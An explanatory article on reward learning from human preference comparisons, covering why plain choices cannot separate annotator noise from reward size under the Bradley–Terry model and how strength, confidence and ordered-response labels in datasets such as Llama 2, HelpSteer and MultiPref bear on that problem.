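# Strength and confidence reports in preference comparisons, and what they reveal about noise and reward scale

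## Why can plain choices not separate noise from the size of a preference?

Reward learning teaches a machine what people want when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. A person picks one option from each of many pairs, and an algorithm fits a numerical score, called the reward, under which those picks would be likely. The best-known use of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

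Annotators, the people who supply these preferences, usually record only which option they prefer. Some projects also ask how much better that option is, or how sure the annotator feels. Those answers take extra effort, so it helps to know what the plain choice leaves out.

Maya eats at an office canteen that serves two soups a day. When the soups are lentil and tomato, she takes lentil about 73 times in 100. She may like lentil only slightly more, so that a passing whim is enough to make her take tomato. Or she may like it a good deal more but choose carelessly, in a hurry and without reading the board. Counting her choices for another year would make the 73% more exact, but it would not show which explanation is right.

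### The Bradley–Terry model

The difference in reward between two options is the reward gap, written Δ. Comparison noise is the tendency of a person's choice between the same two options to vary, or to go against the one that person values more. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard account of such choices, ties the two together:

P(lentil over tomato) = σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The rationality parameter β sets how sharply the choice probability responds to the gap. At β = 0 Maya is equally likely to choose either soup, and as β grows the probability that she chooses the better one approaches 1. Many papers use the inverse, 1/β, and call it the temperature, so a high temperature means noisy choices.

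Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, call this the dominant model for safety training of large language models. They explain its success by noting that people do make more mistakes when two options are close in value. But *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) points out that, under the formula, a person picks the better item more often if β is higher or if the difference in reward is greater. The pick alone doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

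### The same choices from two different people

Here are two versions of Maya, with onion soup added to the menu.

| | β | Gap, lentil over tomato | Picks lentil over tomato | Gap, lentil over onion | Picks lentil over onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with mild tastes | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 1 | 88% |
| Careless, with strong tastes | 1 | 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% |

In both rows, βΔ is 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so the choice probabilities are the same, at σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and σ(2) ≈ 0.88. In general, the log-odds of a choice, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal βΔ. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Unlimited choices would determine p, and therefore βΔ, but not β or Δ separately, so only the product is identifiable. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) state in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that multiplying every reward by c and dividing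 β by c leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged.

Adding onion soup did not separate noise from the size of Maya's preferences, and adding a hundred more soups would not either. But in both rows, lentil's lead over onion is twice its lead over tomato. So as long as Maya's β stays the same from pair to pair, her choices give the relative sizes of her reward gaps as well as their order. This is possible only because she sometimes makes mistakes. If she never did, she would choose the soup with the higher reward every time, and her choices would give only the ranking. Her choices still don't determine the reward scale, the unit in which all of her gaps are measured.

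The problem also arises without the logistic curve. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a model in which each option's value follows a bell curve, and the model learns both the mean and the spread. They prove that multiplying all the means and spreads by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. The Bradley–Terry reward avoids this ambiguity only because the usual version of the model fixes the amount of noise in advance.

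### Conventions set the unit and measure nothing

The usual fix is to set β to 1. The standard training loss for a reward model, as Lambert gives it, is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r_chosen and r_rejected are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. This loss has no β, which amounts to setting it to 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) introduces a noise scale for its annotators and then sets it to 1 "for simplicity". *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) says that earlier work mostly left β out or fixed it at a rule-of-thumb value.

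The other common fix sets the scale of the rewards and leaves β free. Suppose Maya's reward for a soup is a weighted sum of its saltiness and thickness. Weights of (3, 4) with β = 1 predict exactly the same choices as weights of (0.6, 0.8) with β = 5. Requiring the weight vector to have length one selects the second description. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use a similar rule. They require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and they estimate the temperature together with the weights. Shejole and colleagues rescale the rewards to a fixed average size after each round of fitting and adjust every β to compensate.

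These conventions are sensible, but they only set a unit, like choosing between metres and feet. A β of 5 obtained this way shows that Maya's choices are decisive, but not whether she chooses carefully or has strong tastes. If β is fixed at 1 instead, the same decisiveness appears as large rewards.

Assuming a value for β is harmless only if the rewards can be rescaled to compensate. Once something else in the calculation has a fixed scale, the assumed β becomes a factual claim that can be wrong. For example, Ghosal and colleagues had their learner search a fixed set of 1,000 candidate reward functions, so it could not double every reward to make up for a β half the correct size. In their simulations, assuming β = 1 for a much noisier person led to clearly worse inferences than using a fitted value.

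### Several people, with one reward function or many

Maya's colleague Tom chooses lentil over tomato 62% of the time, so his log-odds are 0.5 and hers are 1. If they share one reward function, the reward gap between the two options is the same for both. Dividing her log-odds by his cancels the gap, so Maya's β is twice Tom's. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) uses this in a method for people who share utilities (another word for rewards). The method recovers the ratios between their rationality parameters from their choices alone, with no calibration data.

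*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which everything is identifiable up to an additive constant in the rewards and one common scaling factor. The comparisons must link all the options, and the annotators must form a chain in which neighbours have judged at least one common pair of unequal value. The scaling factor may be negative, so a group of reliable annotators with one hostile member fits the data exactly as well as a group of hostile annotators with one reliable member and all the rewards reversed. The method chooses between these two explanations by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber hostile ones. In simulations, it found the correct sign in every run with three reliable annotators and one hostile one, and in no run with the numbers swapped.

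If Tom and Maya may have different reward functions, their choices no longer determine the ratio of their βs. Tom may be as careful as Maya but care half as much about soup, or he may share her rewards and have half her β. Asking him about onion would not settle it, because both explanations predict log-odds half the size of hers on every pair. Log-odds out of proportion to hers would show that they do not share a reward function (again assuming that each person's β is steady), but no pattern of choices could show that they do. Some current methods deliberately drop the assumption of shared rewards. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), for example, describes reward models in which each annotator has a separate weight vector, whose length absorbs the annotator's β.

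Freedman and colleagues point out that three influential language-model projects treated all their feedback as coming from a single person, although the annotators and researchers in them disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. That much disagreement could equally come from noise in the choices of people who want the same thing or from real differences in what careful people want.

### Where the split matters

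The scale of the rewards does not matter for ranking one person's options. Doubling all of Maya's rewards still leaves lentil with the highest reward, so a machine that serves her the highest-reward soup will serve lentil under either row of the table.

The ranking is safe only if Maya's β is the same for every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that a comparison can be hard because the options are close, or because the difference between them is large but difficult to notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. Both kinds produce choices near 50–50, so a Bradley–Terry fit assigns both a small reward gap. In effect, β then varies from pair to pair, and Xing gives an example in which this makes the fitted ranking wrong. In a canteen version of that example, suppose lentil, tomato and onion are worth 2, 1 and 0 to Maya. She takes lentil over tomato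 60% of the time, lentil over onion 60% of the time, and tomato over onion 88% of the time, because only the last difference is easy to spot. She usually picks the better option in every pair, yet if the three pairs come up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards put tomato above lentil. Tomato's 88% win rate over onion raises its fitted reward, because the model cannot account for that difference being easier to notice.

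Xing also found cycles in the log-odds of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. These cycles go beyond sampling error, and no single reward score can reproduce them. Uneven attention would cause such cycles, but so could a mixture of voters with different tastes. The votes are therefore better evidence against the combined assumption of a steady β and a shared reward than for any particular replacement.

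Using plain choices to evaluate risky options also requires assuming that β is the same across comparisons. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good and occasionally catastrophic. The system needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Suppose the canteen's fish special is good nine days in ten and inedible on the tenth. Maya chooses a good special over lentil soup with log-odds of 1, and lentil soup over an inedible special with log-odds of 5. If β is 1 in both comparisons, the special is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 more than the soup on average, and she should order it. If β was only 0.5 in the comparison with the inedible special, the true gap there is 10, the average difference becomes −0.1, and she should order the soup. Doubling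 every reward would change neither result, so the overall unit is irrelevant. The decision depends on the ratio between the two gaps, which plain choices give only if we assume the noise was the same in both comparisons.

Pooling annotators raises the problem in another form. When they all want the same thing, β shows how much each person's answers are worth as evidence, and Yamagata and colleagues report that treating everyone as equally rational gives inaccurate utilities. When they want different things, the split can decide who gets their way. Suppose the canteen will keep only one soup, Maya leans towards lentil with log-odds of 1, and a third colleague, Priya, leans towards tomato with log-odds of 2. If both are equally noisy and the canteen adds up the gaps, tomato wins. If Maya's β is a quarter of Priya's, her gap is twice as large as Priya's and lentil wins. (Adding the gaps at all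 presumes that a unit of reward means the same for both women, which is a further assumption.)

The noise level also affects which question a learner should ask next. Ghosal and colleagues studied a simulated robot that could ask a person either to compare two paths or to demonstrate one. Comparisons were more informative when the person's β was low, and demonstrations were more informative when it was higher, so a robot that assumes the wrong β can ask the less informative question. The wrong β also distorts what the robot learns from the answers. They prove that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood the learner assigns to the true reward shrinks exponentially as its assumed β rises. They advise erring toward a low β.

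### The missing yardstick

Noise would be easier to separate from the size of a preference if we knew the reward gap Δ independently of people's noisy choices. Ghosal and colleagues arrange this by giving people a reward function and asking them to choose as if it were their own. Since Δ is then known, the log-odds of their choices give β. This assumes that people are as noisy about their own tastes as about a scoring rule they have just been given, which seems doubtful for anything subtler than a path across a grid.

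Fang and colleagues instead add two coarse labels per answer, which record whether it passes a low threshold and whether it passes a high one. The probabilities of passing each threshold give two equations for two unknowns, the answer's mean reward and its spread. The researchers choose the distance between the thresholds, which sets the unit for both.

A graded comparison may offer something similar with one more click. If Maya takes lentil 73% of the time and calls it "much better", we would naturally infer that the gap is large and she chooses carelessly. If she calls it "slightly better", we would infer that the gap is small and she chooses with care. Kaufmann and colleagues add that strength also tells us about pairs nobody has asked about. If lentil is far better than onion and only a little better than tomato, then tomato beats onion. They also warn that strength is hard to measure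 reliably, partly because people have imperfect insight into their own judgements. These inferences hold only if "much better" stands for roughly the same difference in reward each time Maya says it, and isn't just another way of saying how sure she feels.

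## What are annotators asked, and is strength the same as confidence?

Annotators report strength when asked "how much better is it?" and confidence when asked "how sure are you that it is better?" The two usually rise and fall together because large differences tend to be easy to see, but it is easy to find pairs where one is high and the other is low.

Suppose an annotator compares two answers to a question about the capital of Australia. Both say Canberra, but one contains a spelling mistake. The annotator can be certain that the clean answer is better and still think it only slightly better. In the next pair, the answers say how much of a medicine to give a child, and one dose is ten times the other. At least one answer is dangerously wrong, so the gap in quality is probably very large, but an annotator without medical training may be only 60% sure which answer is better.

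Suppose the annotator is certain that the reward gap in the spelling pair is 0.3. In the medicine pair, the annotator thinks the first answer is better by 4 with probability 0.6 and worse by 4 with probability 0.4. Confidence is the probability that the gap is positive, so it is 100% for the spelling pair and 60% for the medicine pair. The strength of the spelling preference is 0.3. The strength of the medicine preference could sensibly be reported as 4, the size of the gap if the annotator has picked correctly, or as 0.8, the average over both possibilities (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4). An annotator who reports the average has mixed some confidence into the strength report, even if the question was only about strength.

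Confidence can also differ from comparison noise. An annotator who is only 60% sure of an answer, but always picks the likelier one, will make the same choice every time the comparison is repeated.

### The question formats

The best-known strength labels come from Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two model responses and labelled how much better it was. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. NVIDIA researchers used a similar scale in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), with three to five annotators for each pair. MultiPref, which Kaufmann and colleagues used to test their method, has 10,461 pairs of responses with four annotations each.

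*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) showed people two videos of a robot serving a drink and gave them a slider to report how strongly they preferred one. *Evaluating Artificial Systems for Pairwise Ranking Tasks Sensitive to Individual Differences* (Liu and Okatani, 2019) instead asked workers how confident they were. The workers compared photographs of objects and judged, for example, which object was glossier or more fragile.

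| Project | Answers on offer | Where a tie goes | Where doubt goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", "negligibly better/ unsure" | Lowest label | Lowest label |
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | "much better", "better", "slightly better", or "Neither response is valid" | "Slightly better", for the shorter response | No separate place |
| MultiPref | "Clear" or "slight" preference, or a tie | Tie | No separate place |
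| Robot slider | 21 positions, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | The middle, 0 | No separate place |
| Robot three-way choice | Either path, or "About Equal" | "About Equal" | No separate place |
| Photographs of objects | A choice, plus "not confident", "somewhat confident" or "very confident" (0, 1 or 2) | No tie option | The confidence score |

The HelpSteer form has seven options. Six record how strongly the annotator prefers one response, with three levels in each direction, scored from −3 to 3 with no 0. The seventh, "Neither response is valid", is for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

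### What the labels mix together

Llama 2's lowest label covers both a tiny gap and a doubtful choice. The annotator with the medicine pair could reasonably choose it, and so could someone comparing two nearly identical answers. The reward model's results don't separate these cases either. Touvron and colleagues report that on their helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs and 54.7% of the lowest-label pairs. Either tiny gaps or large gaps that annotators could not judge would produce agreement that close to chance.

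*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the same ambiguity in its general scale for graded preferences. Annotators choose the middle level when they find the responses approximately equal or when they are unsure which is better. The method matches that level to reward gaps near zero, which is right if the annotator found the responses approximately equal but could be badly wrong if the annotator was unsure.

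The HelpSteer instructions do more to separate strength from confidence. In HelpSteer2, "slightly better" is for minor differences and matters of taste, when neither response is more correct or follows the instructions better. "Much better" applies when, for instance, one answer is correct and the other isn't. HelpSteer3 annotators also rate the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the label should match the difference: at most 1 point for "slightly better", 1 or 2 points for "better", and at least 2 for "much better". The ranges overlap, so a one-point difference fits both "slightly better" and "better". A point may also represent a larger difference in helpfulness in one part of the scale than in another. Still, a label defined this way describes a difference in quality, and the annotator's confidence shouldn't affect it.

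In practice, annotators' doubt probably affects their strength ratings. The HelpSteer2 guide illustrates "better", a middling strength label, with two answers about renewable energy, and its sample justification includes the rather tentative phrase "One could consider @Response 1 the better response".

Wang and colleagues left a tie button out of HelpSteer2 to discourage fence-sitting and make annotators look harder for differences. Annotators use such a button when they have one, and about 26% of the MultiPref annotations that Kaufmann and colleagues worked with are ties. Under the HelpSteer instructions, an annotator who sees a tie should call the shorter response "slightly better". The reward gap in such a pair is roughly zero, but the choice need not be noisy, because the length rule gives the same answer every time. A Bradley–Terry fit would treat these choices as evidence of a real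 preference for short answers.

Scores of 0 appear in the processed HelpSteer2 data, although no annotator could give that score. Wang and colleagues take the three most similar scores for each pair, average them and round the result. They also drop pairs in which those scores are more than 2 apart, so a 0 can come only from annotators who all chose "slightly better" but disagreed about which response was better. The researchers interpret these zeros, 22% of the samples, as low-confidence preferences and exclude them from training. But each annotator may have been quite sure, because "slightly better" includes matters of personal taste, on which confident people can disagree.

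MultiPref's wording is less ambiguous, but a "clear" preference could still mean a large one or an obvious one. In the spelling pair, for example, the preference is obvious but not large. Kaufmann and colleagues treat the label as a report of strength.

On the robot slider, the middle means no preference and the ends mean a strong one. A person can't use it to report that one option is probably much better but that they aren't sure. Wilde and colleagues recognise that people may be uncertain in some answers, and treat this as part of the random error in the slider's position. They also tested a three-way choice that includes "About Equal". One reason to offer that option is that forced choices can become noisier when a person is indifferent. In two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, people found the three-way choice slightly easier than the slider. Their ratings of how expressive the two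 formats were did not differ significantly, which is surprising because the slider has 21 positions and the three-way choice has only three answers.

Liu and Okatani asked about confidence separately because they wanted to estimate what share of people would choose each photograph in a pair, but could afford only a few workers per pair. If all of those workers choose the same photograph, its estimated share based on votes alone is 100%, which may be too high. The confidence scores allow a more cautious estimate.

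To make that estimate, Liu and Okatani convert confidence into a chance of making the same choice again: 50% for "not confident", 75% for "somewhat confident" and 100% for "very confident". These percentages are assumptions. The method also uses one person's chance of repeating a choice to estimate what other people would choose, which fails when confident people disagree. Liu and Okatani recognise that votes can split either because confident people disagree or because people can barely see a difference, as with the glossiness of a plastic cup and a glass mug. But they don't use the scores to tell these two kinds of split apart, because they use them only for pairs on which every worker made the same choice. If some workers on such a pair report doubt, the estimated share falls below 100%. The scores don't measure strength, since a worker can be "very confident" about a trivial difference.

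### Measuring distance by comparing differences

Strength reports draw on an older idea in utility theory. Ranking soups gives us only their order, but if someone can also rank the differences between soups, we can place the soups on a utility scale with an arbitrary zero and unit. Kaufmann and colleagues credit this result to Suppes and Winet (1955) and note that it holds under "reasonable assumptions".

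Maya, the canteen customer, likes onion soup least and lentil most. We can give onion the value 0 and lentil the value 1, an arbitrary choice that sets the zero and the unit. If another soup beats onion by as much as lentil beats that soup, it must be worth 0.5. A soup halfway between that one and lentil must be worth 0.75. With enough soups, we could keep halving the intervals and place any soup as precisely as we liked. Maya only has to judge which of two differences is larger, or that they are equal, without ever giving a number.

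The usual conditions for this are fairly demanding:

- Maya can compare any two differences, and her comparisons are transitive.
- Differences add up. If lentil beats tomato by more than leek beats pea, and tomato beats onion by more than pea beats carrot, then lentil must beat onion by more than leek beats carrot.
- There are enough soups to fill in the intermediate values.
- No difference is infinitely large compared with another, so enough small steps will always exceed a large one.

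A real canteen doesn't meet the third condition. If Maya has only three soups, and she prefers lentil to tomato by more than she prefers tomato to onion, we learn only that tomato is worth less than 0.5. Strength labels lose more information because they sort differences into a few bins. If two pairs both get "better", we don't know which difference is larger. Some researchers avoid the bins by asking which of two preferences is stronger.

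The theory assumes that Maya judges differences consistently, and it includes neither noise nor β. It is appealing here because it offers a way to learn about reward gaps that doesn't depend on her making mistakes.

### Measuring distance by how often choices flip

The Bradley–Terry model instead infers relative distances from Maya's mistakes, provided that her β is the same for every pair. It requires no introspection and, like the ordering of differences, does not fix the unit. But the two methods can disagree about the relative distances.

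If 99% of annotators chose the clean answer in the spelling pair, the log-odds would be about 4.6. If 60% chose the safe dose in the medicine pair, they would be about 0.4. With the same β for both pairs, the spelling mistake would have to matter more than eleven times as much as the dangerous dose. An annotator who understood both pairs would report a stronger preference in the medicine pair. This is a serious objection to treating stated differences and choice frequencies as two measurements of one quantity. Choice frequencies also depend on how easy the options are to compare, and stated differences may depend on something else, such as how many faults the annotator can list.

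Someone who trusts only choices could go further and argue that a stated difference is just talk, because it doesn't change what the person gets. If Maya chooses lentil over tomato, she has to eat the lentil whether she calls it "much better" or "slightly better".

Graded answers are useful because they can disagree with the choice frequencies. Choices already give βΔ, so a report that always matched βΔ would add nothing that more choices couldn't. If an annotator picks an option 99% of the time but calls it only "slightly better", that suggests a small gap with little noise. Calling an option "much better" while picking it only 60% of the time suggests a large gap with a lot of noise. Stated differences can also be checked against each other, because they have to add up. If Maya calls lentil "much better" than tomato, and tomato "much better" than onion, she can't consistently call lentil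 only "slightly better" than onion.

This reply works only if the reports follow the reward gap, and the evidence for that is mixed. In HelpSteer2, the average preference score has a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings, which fits the view that the labels reflect differences in quality. But the annotators rated both responses just before comparing them, so they could have subtracted one rating from the other. Touvron and colleagues also found that annotators agreed more often on pairs with stronger labels. So strength and choice frequency tend to rise together, although this would also happen if the labels partly reflected confidence.

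Kaufmann and colleagues compared the two kinds of signal more directly, by training reward models on MultiPref. Measuring strength by agreement among annotators raised the score on RewardBench 2, a reward-model test, by 3.0 percentage points over plain Bradley–Terry. Using one annotator's stated label raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The comparison was uneven, though, because the agreement score drew on four people and also included their stated labels, counting a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5. Four annotators who all slightly prefer the same response produce a score of 0.5, and so do three who clearly prefer it and one who clearly prefers the other. A small difference that everyone sees can therefore get the same score as a large one that people dispute.

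Checking that the reports add up would not show whether Maya is reporting strength or confidence either. If β is constant, the log-odds of a choice are the reward gaps multiplied by β, so they add up in the same way. Maya could therefore pass every consistency test while reporting how sure she is. The most useful pairs for telling strength from confidence are ones like the spelling and medicine examples, in which a small difference is obvious or a large one is hard to judge.

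## What must a graded answer mean before it can fix the noise level?

Even when an annotator reports strength exactly as asked, we cannot infer β from the reports alone. We also need to know how large a reward gap must be before that annotator says "clearly better". A threshold, written t, is the reward gap at which a person moves from one strength label to the next. What we can learn about noise from graded answers depends mostly on what we may assume about thresholds.

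### The ordered-response model

The standard model of answers on labelled steps starts from the idea that people perceive the reward gap with some random error. Each time they compare two options, they pick the label whose range contains the gap they perceive. If the error has the same logistic shape as in the Bradley–Terry model, then

P(report at least level k) = σ(β(Δ − t_k)).

Here t_k is the threshold for level k, and "at least level k" means a preference of that strength or more for the first option. When t_k is zero, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, so a plain choice is the weakest label. When the gap equals t_k, the person reports level k or a stronger one half the time.

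The model is much older than reward learning. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, credits Agresti with adapting it to graded comparisons in 1992. Rao and Kupper had published a three-answer version in 1967, which lets people express no preference and has thresholds at t and −t. Afsharrad and colleagues, who apply the model to language-model labels, prove that the thresholds must be symmetric around zero if people use the labels the same way in both directions.

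Now multiply the reward gap and every threshold by a constant c, and divide β by c:

(β/c)(cΔ − ct_k) = β(Δ − t_k).

Every label keeps the same probability, so even unlimited graded answers determine only βΔ and each βt_k, not β, Δ or t_k separately. The log-odds of the choice equal βΔ, and subtracting a label's log-odds from them gives βt_k.

Dividing βΔ by βt_k cancels β and gives Δ/t_k, the gap in units of the person's threshold. Plain choices can't give us this ratio. If Maya's ratio for lentil over tomato is 0.5, the gap is half of what she requires before she says "clearly better", but we still don't know how large that requirement is.

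Software will still print a noise estimate if the analyst imposes a convention. *Identification and Scaling of Latent Variables in Ordinal Factor Analysis* (2025) discusses one that places the underlying quantity on the scale of the labels, so that a question with five answers gives values of roughly 1 to 5. Measuring noise in label steps makes the results easy to read, but two people with the same estimate are equally noisy only if their steps are the same size.

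Using only the order of the strength reports avoids thresholds, but it doesn't help identify the reward scale. Kaufmann and colleagues, who rank pairs by strength, note that their method leaves rewards exactly as identifiable as under Bradley–Terry. The strength order still helps because real datasets are finite.

### Two annotators and two explanations

Suppose Anna and Ben each judge a pair of answers many times without remembering their earlier judgements. Anna prefers the first answer 88% of the time and calls it "clearly better" 50% of the time. Ben's figures are 73% and 50%.

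Anna's choice has log-odds of 2 and her label has log-odds of 0, so βΔ = 2 and βt = 2. For Ben, both products are 1. Each sees a gap exactly at the threshold for "clearly", but the difference between them has at least two possible explanations.

| | β | Gap | Threshold for "clearly" | Prefers the first answer | Calls it "clearly better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
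| Ben, if he is noisier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| Ben, if his gap and threshold are smaller | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |

If "clearly better" means the same reward gap for both people, Anna's β is twice Ben's. But their βs are equal if Ben is as precise as Anna, sees half as much difference between the answers, and says "clearly" about differences half as large.

More labels wouldn't settle which explanation of Ben is right, because a label such as "much better" would add one more frequency for each person but also one more unknown threshold. The answers in the other direction don't help either. With mirrored thresholds, the model predicts that Ben will call the second answer "clearly better" 12% of the time, against 2% for Anna, and both explanations of Ben give the same 12%. If his real figure were 5%, we would have to give up the logistic curve or the mirrored thresholds, but we still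 couldn't tell which explanation was right.

The calculation also assumes that the choice and the label are equally noisy. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) drops a similar assumption for ratings of single items. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item at the threshold, and gives ratings and comparisons different levels of precision. It cites earlier evidence that one set of underlying values can fit both kinds of answer well if the model lets their precision differ.

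The same idea works for strength labels. Let β′ be the rationality parameter for the label and β the one for the choice. Then

label log-odds = (β′/β) × choice log-odds − β′t.

If we plot these two quantities for many pairs, the points should fall on a straight line. Its slope shows how precise the labels are compared with the choices, and a slope of 1 means that they are equally precise. The intercept gives only the product β′t, so it doesn't separate the threshold from the noise. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* likewise has to fix one parameter in advance, and it fixes the spread of the items' values.

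### Thresholds in known units

We can tell the two explanations of Ben apart if we know a threshold in reward units. Jackman (2000) explains in *Models for Ordered Outcomes* that an analyst of ordered answers can either fix the noise or fix two thresholds and estimate the noise. A comparison already has one fixed threshold, at zero, where the preference switches from one option to the other (provided the person doesn't favour whichever option comes first). One known label threshold is therefore enough. If Anna's "clearly" begins at a gap of 1, then βt = 2 means her β is 2.

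Jackman illustrates this with an analysis by Krehbiel and Rivers of two US Senate votes on the minimum wage in 1977. Senators chose first between $2.90 and $3.15 an hour, and then between $3.05 and $3.15. If each senator had an ideal figure in mind and voted for whichever proposal was closer to it, the thresholds at which votes switch are the midpoints, $3.025 and $3.10. A standard fit, with the noise set to 1, would put these thresholds about 0.71 units apart. Since they are 7.5 cents apart, one unit of noise is about 10.5 cents.

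A known distance between two thresholds can be enough to fix the noise level, even if neither threshold's location is known. In Bartels's study of three House votes on defence spending in 1981, two of the thresholds depended on an unknown fallback budget, but they were $1.13 billion apart whatever that budget was. In the fitted model, they were 0.183 noise units apart, so one noise unit is about $6.17 billion.

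In both studies, "noise" means the variation among politicians that the recorded facts about them and their constituencies don't explain. It doesn't mean that a senator would vote differently on another day. Someone who fits a similar model to a pool of annotators could unknowingly report differences in taste as carelessness.

Jackman considers thresholds in dollars the exception, since nobody knows where an answer like "Strong Democrat" begins. The thresholds for strength labels are usually unknown too. The HelpSteer3 instructions come closer than most to fixing one, because they reserve "much better" for a difference of at least two helpfulness points. They would let us determine β in points if annotators followed them exactly and a point always stood for the same difference in reward.

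A price can fix the noise level without any labels. Suppose Maya chooses lentil over tomato 73% of the time when both cost the same, and 50% of the time when lentil costs 50p more. Lentil is then worth 50p more to her than tomato. Her log-odds of choosing lentil at equal prices are 1, so her β is 2 per pound. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) suggests studying willingness to pay, with a fixed budget, as a format for language-model feedback.

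This works only if money matters equally to everyone. Kettlewell, Walker and Yoo (2024), in *Alternative Models of Preference Heterogeneity for Elicited Choice Probabilities*, model how Australians choose between cars with different fuels and prices. When preferences are expressed in money, a person's sensitivity to price is the product of how much they care about money and how consistently they choose. Maya's 2 per pound is ambiguous in the same way. If Tom's figure is 1 per pound, he may choose less consistently than Maya, or he may be richer and care less about each pound.

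### Thresholds that stay the same

Without an outside unit, we can still compare noise levels if a threshold stays the same. If Anna and Ben share the threshold for "clearly better", dividing her βt by his cancels t and shows that her β is twice his. They don't need to have the same tastes, or even to judge the same pairs. With plain choices, we could find the ratio of Maya's β to Tom's only by assuming that the two share a reward function.

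We could also assume that Anna and Ben share their rewards and leave their thresholds free. We would then infer from their choices alone that her β is twice his, and from the labels that their thresholds are equal. If we assume that they share both rewards and thresholds, the two ratios have to match, and a mismatch would prove at least one assumption wrong. A match is weaker evidence, because it would also occur if Ben's gap and threshold were both half of Anna's.

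Statisticians can loosen the assumption by letting thresholds depend on a person's characteristics or on the objects compared, as *Models for Paired Comparison Data* describes. We can still identify the ratio of the βs if a few measured characteristics explain the differences in thresholds. But if every person gets a free threshold, we can't, because any difference in βt could come from the threshold.

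The same reasoning applies to one person answering different prompts. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise vary from prompt to prompt. They point out that the spacing of the thresholds can absorb any change in the noise if it may also vary freely with the prompt, but not if all prompts share the same thresholds.

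This could help with Maya's fish special. Her log-odds are 1 for choosing a good special over lentil soup and 5 for choosing the soup over an inedible special, and what she should order depends on whether her β is the same in both comparisons.

Suppose she calls the good special "clearly better" than the soup 27% of the time, which is log-odds of −1. Her choice and her label are 2 apart, so βt = 2. If β and t are the same when she compares the soup with the inedible special, the label there will have log-odds of 5 − 2 = 3, and she will say "clearly" 95% of the time. If β has halved and t has not moved, βt is 1, the label's log-odds are 4, and she will say it 98% of the time. (She says it more often because the same choice frequency now reflects a much larger gap.)

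So Maya could use the labels to decide what to order, even though they don't reveal β. But it would take a few hundred answers to distinguish 95% from 98% with any confidence, and the calculation fails if disgust changes what she means by "clearly".

### Thresholds in units of noise

People may not set their thresholds in units of reward at all. Ben might say "clearly better" when the difference he perceives is large compared with how much his impressions usually vary. His threshold is then t = τ/β, where τ is a fixed number, and the formula becomes

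σ(β(Δ − τ/β)) = σ(βΔ − τ).

He now uses "clearly better" to say how sure he is, whatever the question asked, so β appears only in the product βΔ, which we already know from his choices. Halving both his noise and the reward gap would leave every label frequency unchanged, without any adjustment to τ, so the labels carry no information about β alone.

On this reading, Anna's τ is 2 and Ben's is 1, so Anna wants to be surer before she says "clearly". Their answers rule out a shared threshold in units of noise, because their values of βt would then have been equal. Each person could still have their own threshold in those units.

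The difference matters for training, where some methods attach a margin, m, to each strength label and push the learned reward gap to exceed it. Khorasani and colleagues work with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. They write down two ways of combining a margin with a noise level:

- Inside the noise scaling, the score is β(Δ − m). The margin is in units of reward.
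- Outside the noise scaling, the score is βΔ − m. The margin is in units of noise.

With β = 1 and m = 2, the score is positive only if the reward gap exceeds 2, whether the margin is inside or outside the scaling. If β falls to 0.5, the gap must still exceed 2 with the margin inside, but it must exceed 4 with the margin outside. On noisy prompts, the reward gap required for the same label and margin therefore depends on where the margin is placed.

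Khorasani and colleagues found that when some annotators report a stronger preference, another annotator is more likely to agree with them. They acknowledge that this could reflect a larger reward gap or a gap that is larger relative to the noise. We can't determine from the usual data which explanation is right.

### Confidence as a reported probability

A confidence report given as a probability needs no thresholds. If Maya accurately tells us that she chooses lentil over tomato 73% of the time, βΔ is the log-odds of that probability, or about 1. Estimating βΔ from her choices with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 500 lunches.

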